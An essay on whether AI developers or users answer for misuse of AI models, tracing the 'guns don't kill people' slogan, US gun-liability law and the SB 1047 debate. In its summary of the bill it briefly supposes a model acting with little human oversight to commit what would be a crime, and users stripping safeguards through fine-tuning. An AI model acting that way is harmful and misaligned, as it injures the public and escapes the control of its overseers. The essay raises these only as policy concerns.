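# "Guns Don't Kill People" and the Question of Who Answers for AI Misuse: Developers or Users

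## What the slogan claims, and how law treats harm done through another person

American opponents of gun control use the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" to argue that blame for a shooting belongs to the person who pulled the trigger, not to the weapon or the company that made it. The same argument now appears in disputes about artificial intelligence. Here, the user is someone who commits, for example, fraud or a cyberattack with an AI model. The developer is the company or group that trained the model and released it or offered access to it. Misuse means that someone other than the developer did harm with a model that worked as built. Whether the developer should pay alongside the user was one of the questions in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models, and both sides made the comparison with guns.

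### Where the slogan comes from

Nobody has established who coined the slogan. The earliest dated example in Popik's *Guns don't kill people—people kill people* is an Associated Press story of 31 May 1959 about television Westerns and the boom in gun sales. In it Fred A. Roff Jr., president of the gun maker Colt, said the company's big concern was getting guns only to people who knew how to use them safely, and then added the slogan's two sentences. So the first known speaker was a manufacturer, and he was conceding that it matters who gets a gun. This Day in Quotes' *Wayne LaPierre's (in)famous "jack-booted government thugs" quote…* (2016) likewise reports that the line once served as a safety warning.

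The slogan became a political argument during the 1960s. It appeared in letters to newspapers and in a 1968 advertisement against federal gun legislation, and the writer Carl Bakal was already calling it an adage of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known American gun-rights organisation. According to Popik, NRA members were fond of the line, but the organisation never made it an official slogan. Scott Melzer's book *Gun Crusaders* (2009) dates it much earlier, to the campaign against New York's 1911 law requiring a police permit for a firearm. The idea may be that old, but 1959 is the safer date for the exact wording.

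A Nebraska newspaper reader made the obvious retort in December 1963: on the same reasoning, why control the sale of dope or poison?

### Two claims in one sentence

In *Here's Why the NRA's Favorite Gun Slogan is Complete Baloney*, the gun-control advocate Henigan (2016) explains well why the slogan persuades people even though its first half, "guns don't kill people," looks false. The second half, "people kill people," is undeniable, and its truth seems to make the first half more believable.

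People who repeat the slogan may mean either of two things by it. One is a claim about causes: a person set on killing will manage it with whatever is to hand, so the weapon makes no difference to how many die. The other is a claim about blame: only the person who chose the harm answers for it. Either could be true without the other. The claim about blame, written out as an argument, goes like this:

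1. Tools have no intentions.
2. Responsibility for a harm belongs to those who choose.
3. That responsibility is exclusive: once somebody has chosen the harm, nobody else answers for it.
4. So the maker of the tool does not answer for it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises, which imply that the gunman is responsible and the gun is not. They don't show that the manufacturer is blameless, because the people who run it also chose what to build, which safety features to fit and whom to sell to. Clearing the manufacturer requires the third premise, which the slogan leaves unstated.

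One person's responsibility for a harm need not reduce another's. The slogan assumes that it must, but this assumption fails in ordinary cases. If a man hands his car keys to a friend who is plainly drunk, and the friend runs someone over, the owner has done something wrong even though the friend chose to drive. Blaming the owner doesn't make the friend less guilty. Similarly, if a customer tells a shopkeeper that he means to burn down his neighbour's house tonight, and the shopkeeper sells him the petrol, most people would blame both.

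A defender of the slogan could argue more modestly that suppliers are responsible only when they had a warning about the particular buyer. The car owner and the shopkeeper each knew something about the person in front of them, while a manufacturer sells to thousands of strangers, nearly all of them harmless. This position is reasonable, but it is much weaker than the slogan because it makes responsibility depend on what the supplier knew and could have done. Courts take roughly the same approach.

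The unqualified version still appears in talk about AI. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling a US Senate hearing that the company wants to give adults freedom and "to trust them to be responsible with the tool". They argue that such framing moves the blame for weak safeguards onto users, though they say they do not mean to excuse individual misuse. Altman's remark alone does not commit him to premise three, because one can trust adults with a tool and still owe something to the people they injure.

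### Is the gun only a tool?

A tool that intends nothing may still carry values that its makers built into it. The value-neutrality thesis denies this, holding that technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its uses are. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, but Joseph Pitt defends it in his 2014 essay "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reconstructs his argument as follows. If artifacts contained values in any interesting sense, we could find those values by examining the artifacts. We cannot, so either they contain none or the claim that they do is trivial. Pitt's test case is the low bridges over the Long Island parkways, which the planner Robert Moses allegedly designed to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who depended on buses to reach the beaches. (Historians dispute the story.) Pitt asks his opponents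 to point to the racism on the blueprint. The blueprint lists the clearance among many other numbers, and the bridge itself is bricks and stones.

Miller answers that some physical features can be reasonably justified only by a value-laden purpose, and that an object embodies the value when it needs those features to serve that purpose. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, thinks Miller's rebuttal fails but also concludes that artifacts can embody values. Heyndels argues that a list of physical properties is not enough to describe an artifact, because people make artifacts to do a job. We can find out empirically what that job is, and often which values it involves.

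Who is liable does not depend on who wins this dispute. Even if Pitt is right that values exist only in people and their decisions, the builder is one of those people, and a manufacturer can be careless in making a neutral gun. Pitt himself grants that people build things with ends in mind. He worried that users would escape blame by pointing at the machine. Miller replies that the charge "cuts both ways", since weapon companies escape blame by saying that they merely provide neutral tools.

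The French philosopher Bruno Latour criticized both the slogan and its opposite, "guns kill people", in *On Technical Mediation* (1994) and again in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope*. He thinks both sides wrongly treat the person and the object as already fixed before they come together. He describes an angry man who wants revenge but isn't strong enough to take it, so he picks up a gun. Three things can happen. The man may carry out his original plan faster, as the NRA's view implies. The gun may determine what he does and turn a good citizen into a criminal, as "guns kill people" implies. Or the man may form a new goal, which Latour considers the most common result. He wanted only to hurt someone, but with a gun in his hand, he wants to kill. Latour calls this combined actor a "citizen-gun" and argues that responsibility must be shared among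 everything that went into it.

Latour's claim that holding a gun changes what a person wants is true of some people but not others, so it can't be a general law. Miller, discussing a similar view of Peter-Paul Verbeek's, compares two memories. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years of military service and felt as if he were carrying a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Latour's claim also doesn't help a court divide damages, since a gun can't pay them or learn to be more careful. It is more useful for drawing attention to the people who supply guns. Latour points out that one could redescribe the gun as something the gun lobby puts into children's hands, and that description replaces the tool with a commercial network that includes people who can answer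 for what they do.

### Does the weapon change how many die?

Braga and Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, tested the causal claim on criminal shootings in Boston from 2010 to 2014. They took their approach from a 1972 article by Franklin Zimring and compared shootings by the calibre of the gun, which is roughly the width of the bullet. If shooters with large-calibre guns are no more determined or skilful than shooters with small-calibre guns, any difference in how often their victims die must come from the weapon.

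The police files covered 221 killings and 1,012 non-fatal shootings. The researchers took nearly all of the killings and a random sample of the non-fatal shootings. They knew the calibre in 367 cases, split almost evenly between victims who died and victims who survived. They found no statistically significant link between calibre and the victim's age, sex, race or record, the motive, the number of shots, or the number and place of the wounds. The odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) were about 2.3 times as high with medium calibres such as the 9 mm as with small ones such as the .22, and about 4.5 times as high with large ones such as the .45. The researchers estimated from their model that there would have been 39.5% fewer gun homicides if every shooter had used a small-calibre gun and all else had been unchanged.

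Those figures depend somewhat on the statistical adjustment. In the raw counts, 23 of 61 small-calibre victims died, compared with 100 of 213 for medium and 60 of 93 for large, which gives odds ratios of about 1.5 and 3 relative to small calibre. The odds of death still rise with calibre, but less steeply. The guns weren't randomly assigned, so large-calibre shooters may have been more determined in ways the files don't record. The data also cover only one city over five years.

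Even so, the strong causal reading, that the weapon makes no difference, looks wrong. The study leaves open how many people would kill by other means if they had no gun, and experts disagree widely. Braga and Cook cite a RAND survey that asked specialists what share of prevented gun homicides would happen anyway. The median answer was 90% among those who favoured permissive gun laws and 20% among those who favoured restrictive ones. None of this establishes that a manufacturer is to blame, but it does mean that a maker's decisions about what to sell can change the number of deaths, which is the starting point for the law's interest.

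### What the law asks of a supplier

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation. In the United States, judges have developed most of it case by case, and it differs from state to state. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains how it might apply to AI developers. Under the default rule, negligence, you pay for harm you caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, you pay even if you took reasonable care. Courts reserve strict liability for a few activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and usually decline to apply it to the maker of a dangerous object once the object has left the maker's hands. Defective products have their own rules, which are stricter in some states than in others.

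Besides showing carelessness, the victim must show that it caused the injury and was a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible. A supplier can respond with a legal version of the slogan, arguing that the criminal's free choice broke the chain of causation. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to accept that argument only if a reasonable person in the supplier's position would not have foreseen the misuse. AI developers will struggle to argue this, since many of them have publicly warned of serious misuse. In the article's example, a company releases a powerful model without testing it for misuse or fitting decent safeguards, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that he could not have written otherwise. A court could plausibly hold that company liable.

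A court might also refuse to impose liability. Courts can interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly, and some have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. Congress later wrote a version of that protection into federal law in the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005.

The man with the car keys falls under a narrower doctrine, negligent entrustment, which covers supplying a dangerous thing to someone the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may learn that a particular user is likely to misuse it, but one that lets anyone download the model usually won't. A claim about missing safeguards doesn't require such knowledge, because the fault lies in how the developer built or released the product.

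### Who has a reason to prevent the harm

Blame concerns harm already done, but liability also changes what people do beforehand. A hypothetical example shows how much depends on who pays. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some user will do $500 million of damage with a model, and the developer can cut that chance to 0.2% by spending $2 million. The expected damage falls from $5 million to $1 million, so for society as a whole, spending the $2 million is worthwhile because it prevents $4 million in expected damage.

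Now suppose that only the guilty user is liable, and that he owns $50,000. The victims can recover one ten-thousandth of their loss. The developer owes nothing whether or not it buys the safeguard, so the law gives it no reason to spend a cent (its reputation might). Economists call a cost that lands on outsiders like this an externality, and *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues for liability as a way of handing the cost back to the companies that create the risk. The developer's expected costs under each rule are:

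| Who is liable | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| User only | $0 | $2 million |
| Developer, strict liability | $5 million | $3 million |
| Developer, negligence | $5 million | $2 million |

The last row assumes that a court would count the safeguard as reasonable care. Both forms of developer liability make the safeguard the cheaper choice if the developer can pay. A firm worth $100 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss without the safeguard is $1 million. This is less than the safeguard costs, so the firm will skip it under either rule. Van der Merwe and colleagues give this limit as one reason why lawsuits cannot replace regulation.

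A serious objection to making developers pay for all harm is that a developer who does so but collects only part of the benefit may withhold a product that would leave the world better off. Suppose the model in the example would earn its developer $2.5 million before safety costs and bring $20 million of benefit to people who never pay for it. Strict liability costs the developer $3 million, so it drops the project, and society loses a net gain of $19.5 million. Under negligence, the developer pays $2 million for the safeguard, keeps $500,000 and releases the model. The victims then bear the remaining $1 million of expected harm without compensation from the developer.

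The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence should be the main rule for AI developers, partly because it takes better account of benefits to outsiders than rival rules do. Ramakrishnan also identifies a problem that no choice of liability rule removes. A company that expects to be sued over dangers it knew about has a reason not to look for them, or not to tell anyone what it finds, and developers are best placed to look for dangers in the newest models.

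## When US law lets victims sue gun makers

### The lawsuits before 2005

Victims of gun crime in the United States began suing manufacturers in the 1980s, and cities joined them in the late 1990s. Chicago's 1998 suit named 22 manufacturers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). The city accused the industry of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community's health or safety, and cited what shootings cost its police, fire department and public hospital. New Orleans had already sued over design, arguing that manufacturers should have used technology that lets only the owner fire a gun. *The Contours of Gun Industry Immunity*, by Levin and Lytton, counts more than thirty suits by local governments.

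Most of the plaintiffs lost, though not all for the same reason. In *Hamilton v. Beretta*, relatives of people killed with handguns, and one man who had survived a shooting, said that manufacturers distributed their guns so carelessly that many reached criminals. A federal jury found several companies negligent. On appeal, the federal judges asked New York's highest court whether manufacturers owed the victims a duty of care in distributing guns, and in 2001 that court said no. It reasoned that a distributor, a dealer and often a trafficker or thief stood between the manufacturer and the shooter. The plaintiffs hadn't shown that the companies could have kept these particular guns from reaching the shooters, and a duty to every possible victim of gun crime would have had no obvious limit. The court added that it might find a duty in a different case.

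*Merrill v. Navegar*, also from 2001, arose from a massacre in a San Francisco office building, where a man killed eight people with guns that included two Navegar pistols. The company had advertised "excellent resistance to fingerprints". California's Supreme Court rejected the victims' negligence claim because a state statute barred courts from finding a gun defective on the ground that its risks outweighed its benefits, and the judges thought the victims were in effect making that argument. The legislature repealed the statute the following year.

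The supreme courts of Ohio and Indiana, however, let suits by Cincinnati and Gary go forward in 2002 and 2003. The industry persuaded 34 state legislatures to grant it immunity and took its case to Congress, where supporters warned that a single successful suit could destroy the industry. Opponents of immunity replied that only 57 of some 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved gun companies. That figure is weak evidence against this warning, because one city's claim could be worth more than thousands of ordinary ones.

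### What Congress passed

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) became law on 26 October 2005, after passing the Senate 65 to 31 and the House 283 to 144. The Act, reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), protects licensed manufacturers, importers and dealers, as well as ammunition sellers and trade associations. Unless an exception applies, nobody, including a government, may sue them in any American court over harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun, ammunition or a gun part. This bar covers requests for a court order as well as claims for money, and Congress applied it to suits already under way.

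In its findings, Congress objected to making an industry pay for harm "solely caused by others". Hardly anyone thinks a company should pay for harm that was entirely somebody else's fault, and the slogan rests on the assumption that every deliberate crime is such a case. But the clause that bars the lawsuits doesn't include the word "solely". Harm can result from criminal misuse even if a manufacturer's carelessness helped bring the misuse about, so the clause also covers cases of shared responsibility. Senator Dianne Feinstein raised this during the debate, saying that under traditional principles companies may be liable for their negligence "even if others are liable as well".

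Congress then made six exceptions. These suits may go ahead:

1. A victim's suit against someone convicted of supplying a gun knowing that the recipient would use it in a serious crime.
2. A suit against a seller for negligent entrustment, or for negligence per se, which means that breaking a safety law counts as carelessness without further proof.
3. A suit against a manufacturer or seller that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Lawyers call this the predicate exception.
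4. A suit for breach of contract or warranty over the purchase of the gun.
5. A suit over injury or damage from a defect in the gun's design or manufacture, with a limit discussed below.
6. An action by the US Attorney General to enforce the main federal gun statutes.

The second exception applies only to sellers, which the Act defines as importers, dealers and ammunition sellers, so it does not cover a company that only manufactures guns. Dealers have lost several cases. In 2015, for example, a jury ordered a gun shop to pay nearly $6 million to two police officers shot with a handgun it had sold. Levin and Lytton wrote in 2023 that no plaintiff, before or after the Act, had ever won a judgment against a manufacturer over criminal misuse that survived appeal.

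An earlier version of the bill would have kept companies liable for recklessness and gross negligence. Congress dropped that provision, so victims cannot sue even for extreme carelessness unless the case fits one of the six exceptions.

### When a crime counts as the only cause

The fifth exception lets people sue over a defective gun used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Congress came closest to enacting the slogan "guns don't kill people" in the limit it put on this exception. If the gun went off because of "a volitional act that constituted a criminal offense", courts must treat that act as "the sole proximate cause" of the injury.

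In the kind of claim New Orleans had in mind, a thief steals a pistol and shoots a shopkeeper. The shopkeeper can prove that a cheap lock would have made the pistol useless to the thief, and that the manufacturer rejected the lock to save a few dollars. A court applying ordinary law would ask whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the theft and whether the lock was a reasonable precaution. Under PLCAA, the answers don't affect the design claim, because Congress has declared the thief the only legal cause.

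The Act goes further than the slogan, since it can protect a gun maker even when the shooter meant no harm. In *Adames v. Sheahan*, a 13-year-old in Illinois took the magazine out of his father's Beretta, thought this had unloaded it, pulled the trigger and killed his friend. The friend's parents sued Beretta because the pistol could still fire the round left in its chamber. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled against them in 2009. The boy had meant to pull the trigger, and a juvenile court had found that doing so amounted to involuntary manslaughter, so under the Act his conduct was the sole proximate cause of the death.

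### Suing a company that broke the law

Most of the argument since 2005 has been about the predicate exception. Some cases under it are simple. In one, an Ohio dealer allegedly sold 87 handguns to a trafficker in a single transaction, and somebody later shot a student with one of them. In 2012 a New York appeals court let the student sue the dealer, the distributor and the manufacturer because he alleged that they had knowingly violated federal gun law.

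It is less clear which other laws count. PLCAA requires a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, and many general laws apply to gun companies without mentioning guns. In 2008 the federal appeals court that covers New York ruled that the state's general nuisance statute does not qualify. The court said a law qualifies if it expressly regulates guns, if courts have applied it to gun sales, or if it clearly bears on gun sales. A year later, the federal appeals court for the western states also rejected statutes that merely write judge-made claims, such as negligence, into a state's code.

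In 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In *Soto v. Bushmaster*, victims' families used the state's consumer-protection law, which bans unfair trade practices, to sue the companies that made and sold his Bushmaster rifle. They alleged that the companies advertised the rifle for waging war and killing people rather than for hunting or self-defence. The gunman had dreamed as a child of joining the army, and the families said he chose the Bushmaster from the guns available to him because of its military image.

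Connecticut's Supreme Court let the marketing claim proceed in 2019. *What It Takes to Write Statutes that Hold the Firearms Industry Accountable* (Feldman, 2024) explains the judges' reasoning: no federal or state law dealt specifically with gun marketing when Congress passed PLCAA, so the word "marketing" would mean nothing unless Congress had general consumer-protection laws in mind. The court also relied on the phrase "solely caused by others", which in the court's view does not describe a shooting that a company's illegal advertising helped cause.

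The ruling did not establish that the advertisements had influenced anyone, which would have been hard to prove because the gunman's mother had bought the rifle. No jury heard the evidence. In 2022, after Remington, the manufacturer, had gone through bankruptcy, its insurers settled with the families for $73 million.

Mexico brought a far larger claim in 2021, when it sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. The country has two legal gun shops, and its government estimates that smugglers bring in 200,000 guns a year from the United States. Mexico alleged that the companies supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, failed to impose controls to prevent such sales, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to drug cartels. Some of the guns had Spanish names or images from Mexican history. Helping a dealer make an illegal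 gun sale is a federal crime, so Mexico argued that the companies had knowingly broken a gun law and that the predicate exception applied. A federal appeals court agreed in 2024.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against Smith & Wesson. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. The Court had little doubt that some dealers sell to traffickers and that the manufacturers know it. But it held that a company has to take part in a crime and want it to succeed to be an accomplice, and that knowing some customers will misuse its products isn't enough.

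Kagan's example of a real accomplice was Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy in a 1943 case. It sold one small-town doctor at least 5,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. That is at least 300 times the normal amount. The pharmacy also gave him special discounts, and it did all this after officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier.

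Mexico alleged nothing comparable. Its complaint did not name the rogue dealers or identify any particular illegal sale. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, not to dealers, and Mexico itself said they treated rogue and honest dealers alike. The rifles that cartels liked were also legal and popular with ordinary buyers. The Court regarded the missing controls as a failure to act, which rarely makes anyone an accomplice.

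The justices did not decide whether the companies had been careless. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that PLCAA doesn't let a plaintiff win by showing a manufacturer's negligence alone, so Mexico had to accuse the companies of taking part in crimes. The Court also did not consider whether the cartels' own crimes broke the chain of proximate cause, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. The appeals court had said that a third party's crime does not always break the chain, because the predicate exception would be useless if it did.

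### State laws since 2021

In 2021, New York passed a law written to fit the exception. It forbids gun companies to knowingly or recklessly endanger the public through unlawful or unreasonable conduct. They must also use "reasonable controls and procedures" to prevent the illegal sale, possession and use of their products. These include securing stock against theft and refusing to sell to straw purchasers, who buy guns for people barred from owning them. The state's attorney general, city lawyers and injured people can sue. California, New Jersey, Delaware and Washington passed similar laws. In Chicago's suit against the pistol maker Glock, the city's *Motion for Leave to File Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) cites an Illinois version.

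The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, and fourteen companies challenged New York's law and lost in July 2025. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit held that the law expressly regulates guns and can therefore support a suit under the predicate exception. Because the challengers attacked the whole statute before anyone had enforced it against them, they had to show that it could never be applied lawfully. The judges gave a counterexample in which a manufacturer knowingly skips background checks and illegally sells a gun to someone who then commits a shooting.

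Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed reluctantly, because of the court's 2008 precedent. He called the law an attempt to "end-run PLCAA" and expected many suits under it to fail. New York's law covers reckless conduct, for instance, while the federal exception requires a knowing violation.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal on 15 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Won't Hear Gun Industry Challenge to NY Liability Law* (2026). New York's law therefore stands, but the refusal sets no precedent, and a company can still argue that PLCAA blocks a particular suit. Courts will test that argument in cases like those that Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way* (2026) describes. New York's attorney general has accused distributors of sending tens of thousands of unfinished gun parts into the state, where buyers turned them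 into "ghost guns" without serial numbers. Survivors of a mass shooting in Buffalo have also sued under the law, according to Everytown Law's *Victory for Gun Safety*.

Levin and Lytton think courts have misunderstood PLCAA's purpose. On their reading, Congress blocked claims created by judges but left legislatures free to create new ones. The statute's findings support this reading, since Congress complained there that "a maverick judicial officer or petit jury" might expand liability in ways no legislature had contemplated. Most of the exceptions that matter after a shooting also depend on a statute. Negligent entrustment fits less well because judges created it, but Levin and Lytton reply that PLCAA supplies its own definition. The industry objects that states are doing by legislation what they could not do in court, and Levin and Lytton answer that the predicate exception is meant to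 allow this.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson came close to this view in a separate opinion in the Mexico case. She wrote that Congress wanted the democratic process to set the terms of gun control, and faulted Mexico for attacking practices that legislatures had declined to prohibit. Even the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, takes a similar view of the Act. Its *Mexico, U.S. Gun Control Activists Lose Big at Supreme Court* (2025) presents the Act as a defence against suits that use courts to impose gun control "rejected by elected legislatures". This objection to bypassing legislatures is weak against a law that an elected legislature has passed.

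A state can set new duties for gun companies, but under the predicate exception a victim must still prove proximate cause and a knowing violation. Ordinary negligence doesn't require a knowing violation, so Levin and Lytton go too far when they suggest that legislatures can achieve exactly what the blocked suits were meant to achieve.

### Is the protection unusual?

Congress has restricted lawsuits against vaccine makers, and against websites over what their users post, as well as against gun makers. So it is too strong, taken literally, to say that no other industry has protection like the gun industry's, as gun-control groups such as Giffords and Everytown do and Feinstein did in 2005. But people injured by vaccines can apply to a compensation fund, whereas PLCAA gives shooting victims nothing in place of the lawsuits it blocks.

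Defenders of the Act say it only stops suits over other people's crimes. In a statement carried by the Miami Herald, a spokesman for the trade association compared suing gun companies for those crimes to holding Anheuser-Busch and Ford responsible for drunk driving. The association's general counsel told Courthouse News that the Act "is codification of bedrock tort law".

Feldman, by contrast, writes that under ordinary law, the maker of a product that attracts criminals as well as lawful customers can be liable for failing to limit the product's appeal or usefulness to the criminals. Feldman cites opioid cases, in which courts allowed claims against drug manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies accused of feeding an illegal market, and suits against the e-cigarette company JUUL for marketing to minors. On this account, the comparison with Ford is too easy, because a carmaker that sold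 a sound car to someone who later drove drunk would probably win without any special statute. A closer comparison would be a drug company that knows its pills are reaching an illegal market through a particular pharmacy and keeps supplying that pharmacy. That case may reach a jury under ordinary law even if the company broke no statute.

Most of the rulings Feldman cites only refused to dismiss a suit at an early stage, so they are weaker evidence than they first appear. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021. *Hamilton* also supports the industry's position, since New York's judges rejected that claim without a federal law requiring it. But the Ohio and Indiana courts had ruled the other way, so there was no settled rule for Congress to codify. The economist Mark Gius, whose study the Congressional Research Service cites, found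 that PLCAA increased handgun production and sales. If he is right, the Act did more than restate existing law.

Nobody knows how the gun suits would have ended without PLCAA, which cut most of them short only seven years after the first cities sued. As Levin and Lytton point out, drug makers won almost all of the early opioid cases, then paid billions of dollars after plaintiffs gathered more evidence and sharpened their claims.

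## How the comparison was used over SB 1047 and open-weight models

### What the bill would have done

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text, which covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power. The developer of such a model had to guard against "critical harm", meaning:

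1. mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
3. mass casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime for a person;
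4. other harms of similar gravity.

Under SB 1047, harm didn't count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without such a model, or if the developer's work hadn't caused or "materially enabled" it. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often have asked whether the criminal could have done the same harm anyway. So the bill included a version of the causal question about guns, and a developer whose model made no difference would not have been liable.

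Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill also required yearly outside audits starting in 2026.

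Only the state attorney general could sue under the bill. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that meant up to $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages. Victims kept any claims they had under ordinary law, and the bill did not excuse users from liability.

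Responsibility for an altered model depended on how much the alteration cost. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and at least 3×10^25 operations on it became the developer of a new model, with all the duties. Anyone who spent less had none, and the original developer had to plan for what such people might do, including removing the safeguards. (Read literally, the bill's definition of a "derivative" left out copies that someone had fine-tuned for under $10 million. That looks like a drafting slip, since the safety protocol had to deal with fine-tuning at any price.)

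The bill had been stricter in its March version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes. That version had no cost threshold, and it also covered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if they performed as well as one trained with that many. Before training, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", and certify the finding under penalty of perjury. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' certifications.

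Wiener added the $100 million threshold by June. In August he dropped the perjury clause and the Division, and replaced an intermediate standard of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that he also agreed, at the request of the AI company Anthropic, that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The final text seems to apply that limit to fines but not to requests for a court order. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to a legislative summary by Bustamante.

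### Motors, explosives and Smith & Wesson

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng (2024) compared an AI model to an electric motor rather than a gun. A motor can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng wrote that if the law made manufacturers liable for every harmful use of their motors, they would shut down or build motors too small to be useful. There might be fewer guided bombs, but we would lose the blenders too. He concluded that regulators should regulate particular applications, not the underlying technology.

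The law Ng imagined would make a motor manufacturer liable for every harmful use, however minor the harm and however careful the manufacturer. SB 1047 never went that far. Even the version he was attacking counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model, and a motor gives a bomb-maker little that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Ng also made the separate point that nobody knows how to build a model that people can't adapt to harmful uses, which matters most for open-weight models.

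Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, answered Ng by comparing AI to explosives. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, he wrote that explosives have good and bad uses, and that we have rules about how companies make them, whom they sell them to and what they must report. He accused Ng of leaving society to pay even for half a billion dollars of damage. Like Ng, he didn't mention guns. The comparison to explosives fits the disasters the bill was about, but almost nothing else people do with a model. Marcus was also unfair to suggest that Ng wanted "an absolute free pass for AI", since Ng accepted regulation of risky applications.

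After the Assembly vote, Jerry Hildenbrand wrote a column for Android Central titled *California's bizarre proposed AI regulations would make things worse, not better*. He called holding Google or Meta responsible for AI misuse "just as dense as holding Smith & Wesson responsible". He added that Apple isn't responsible for crimes committed with a MacBook, nor is the toolmaker Stanley responsible for an assault with a hammer.

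The law treats these companies differently. Stanley would probably win under ordinary law, as would a carmaker sued over drunk driving, while Smith & Wesson can rely on PLCAA even when it has been careless. Hildenbrand also wrote that AI companies "should do their best to prevent users from doing anything illegal". That standard is at least as demanding as reasonable care, so his real objection was to making companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care.

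Anonymous forum posters also brought up gun makers' protection from lawsuits, and one replied to a comparison with chainsaws by pointing out that selling bazookas is illegal. These posts are evidence only that people were making the comparison.

### The case against the bill, and the replies

Most of the opposition relied on some combination of four claims: a model is a general-purpose tool, its developer can't foresee every use, the user is the wrongdoer, and liability would end open release.

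Supporters could accept that models are general-purpose, because the bill dealt with only a few extreme harms. A developer can test whether a model gives working instructions for attacking a power grid without surveying every use of the model. The blogger Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* stressed that the bill spared small companies, since almost none of it applied to anyone who spent less than $100 million on training. The computer scientist Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* could explain the industry's hostility only as fear that a law shaped by worries about catastrophe might lead to harsher ones. Aaronson noted that this objection would apply to any AI regulation.

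The complaint about foresight was partly a misreading. Researchers at Caltech thought it "virtually impossible" to guarantee that no use of a model would end in catastrophe, but as Brookings points out, the bill at that stage asked for "reasonable assurance" and said that this did not mean certainty. A better version of the complaint appears in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, where a critic asks how a developer could know that its view of the risks will match that of "an unknown judge and jury in 10 years". Reasonable care is an old standard, but no case law applied it to releasing a model like these. The bill helped a little by listing evidence for courts to weigh, such as whether a developer's safety protocol was worse than its competitors', though that comparison is not much use if the whole industry is careless.

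The law professor Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, started from the same uncertainty but came to the opposite conclusion. He argued that developers of the most advanced systems should be strictly liable because nobody knows how to make those systems safe. Otherwise, the state would have to prove that a safety plan was inadequate when nobody had yet thought of a better one. He also wanted compulsory insurance, because a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer, and fines based on the danger a model posed rather than its training cost.

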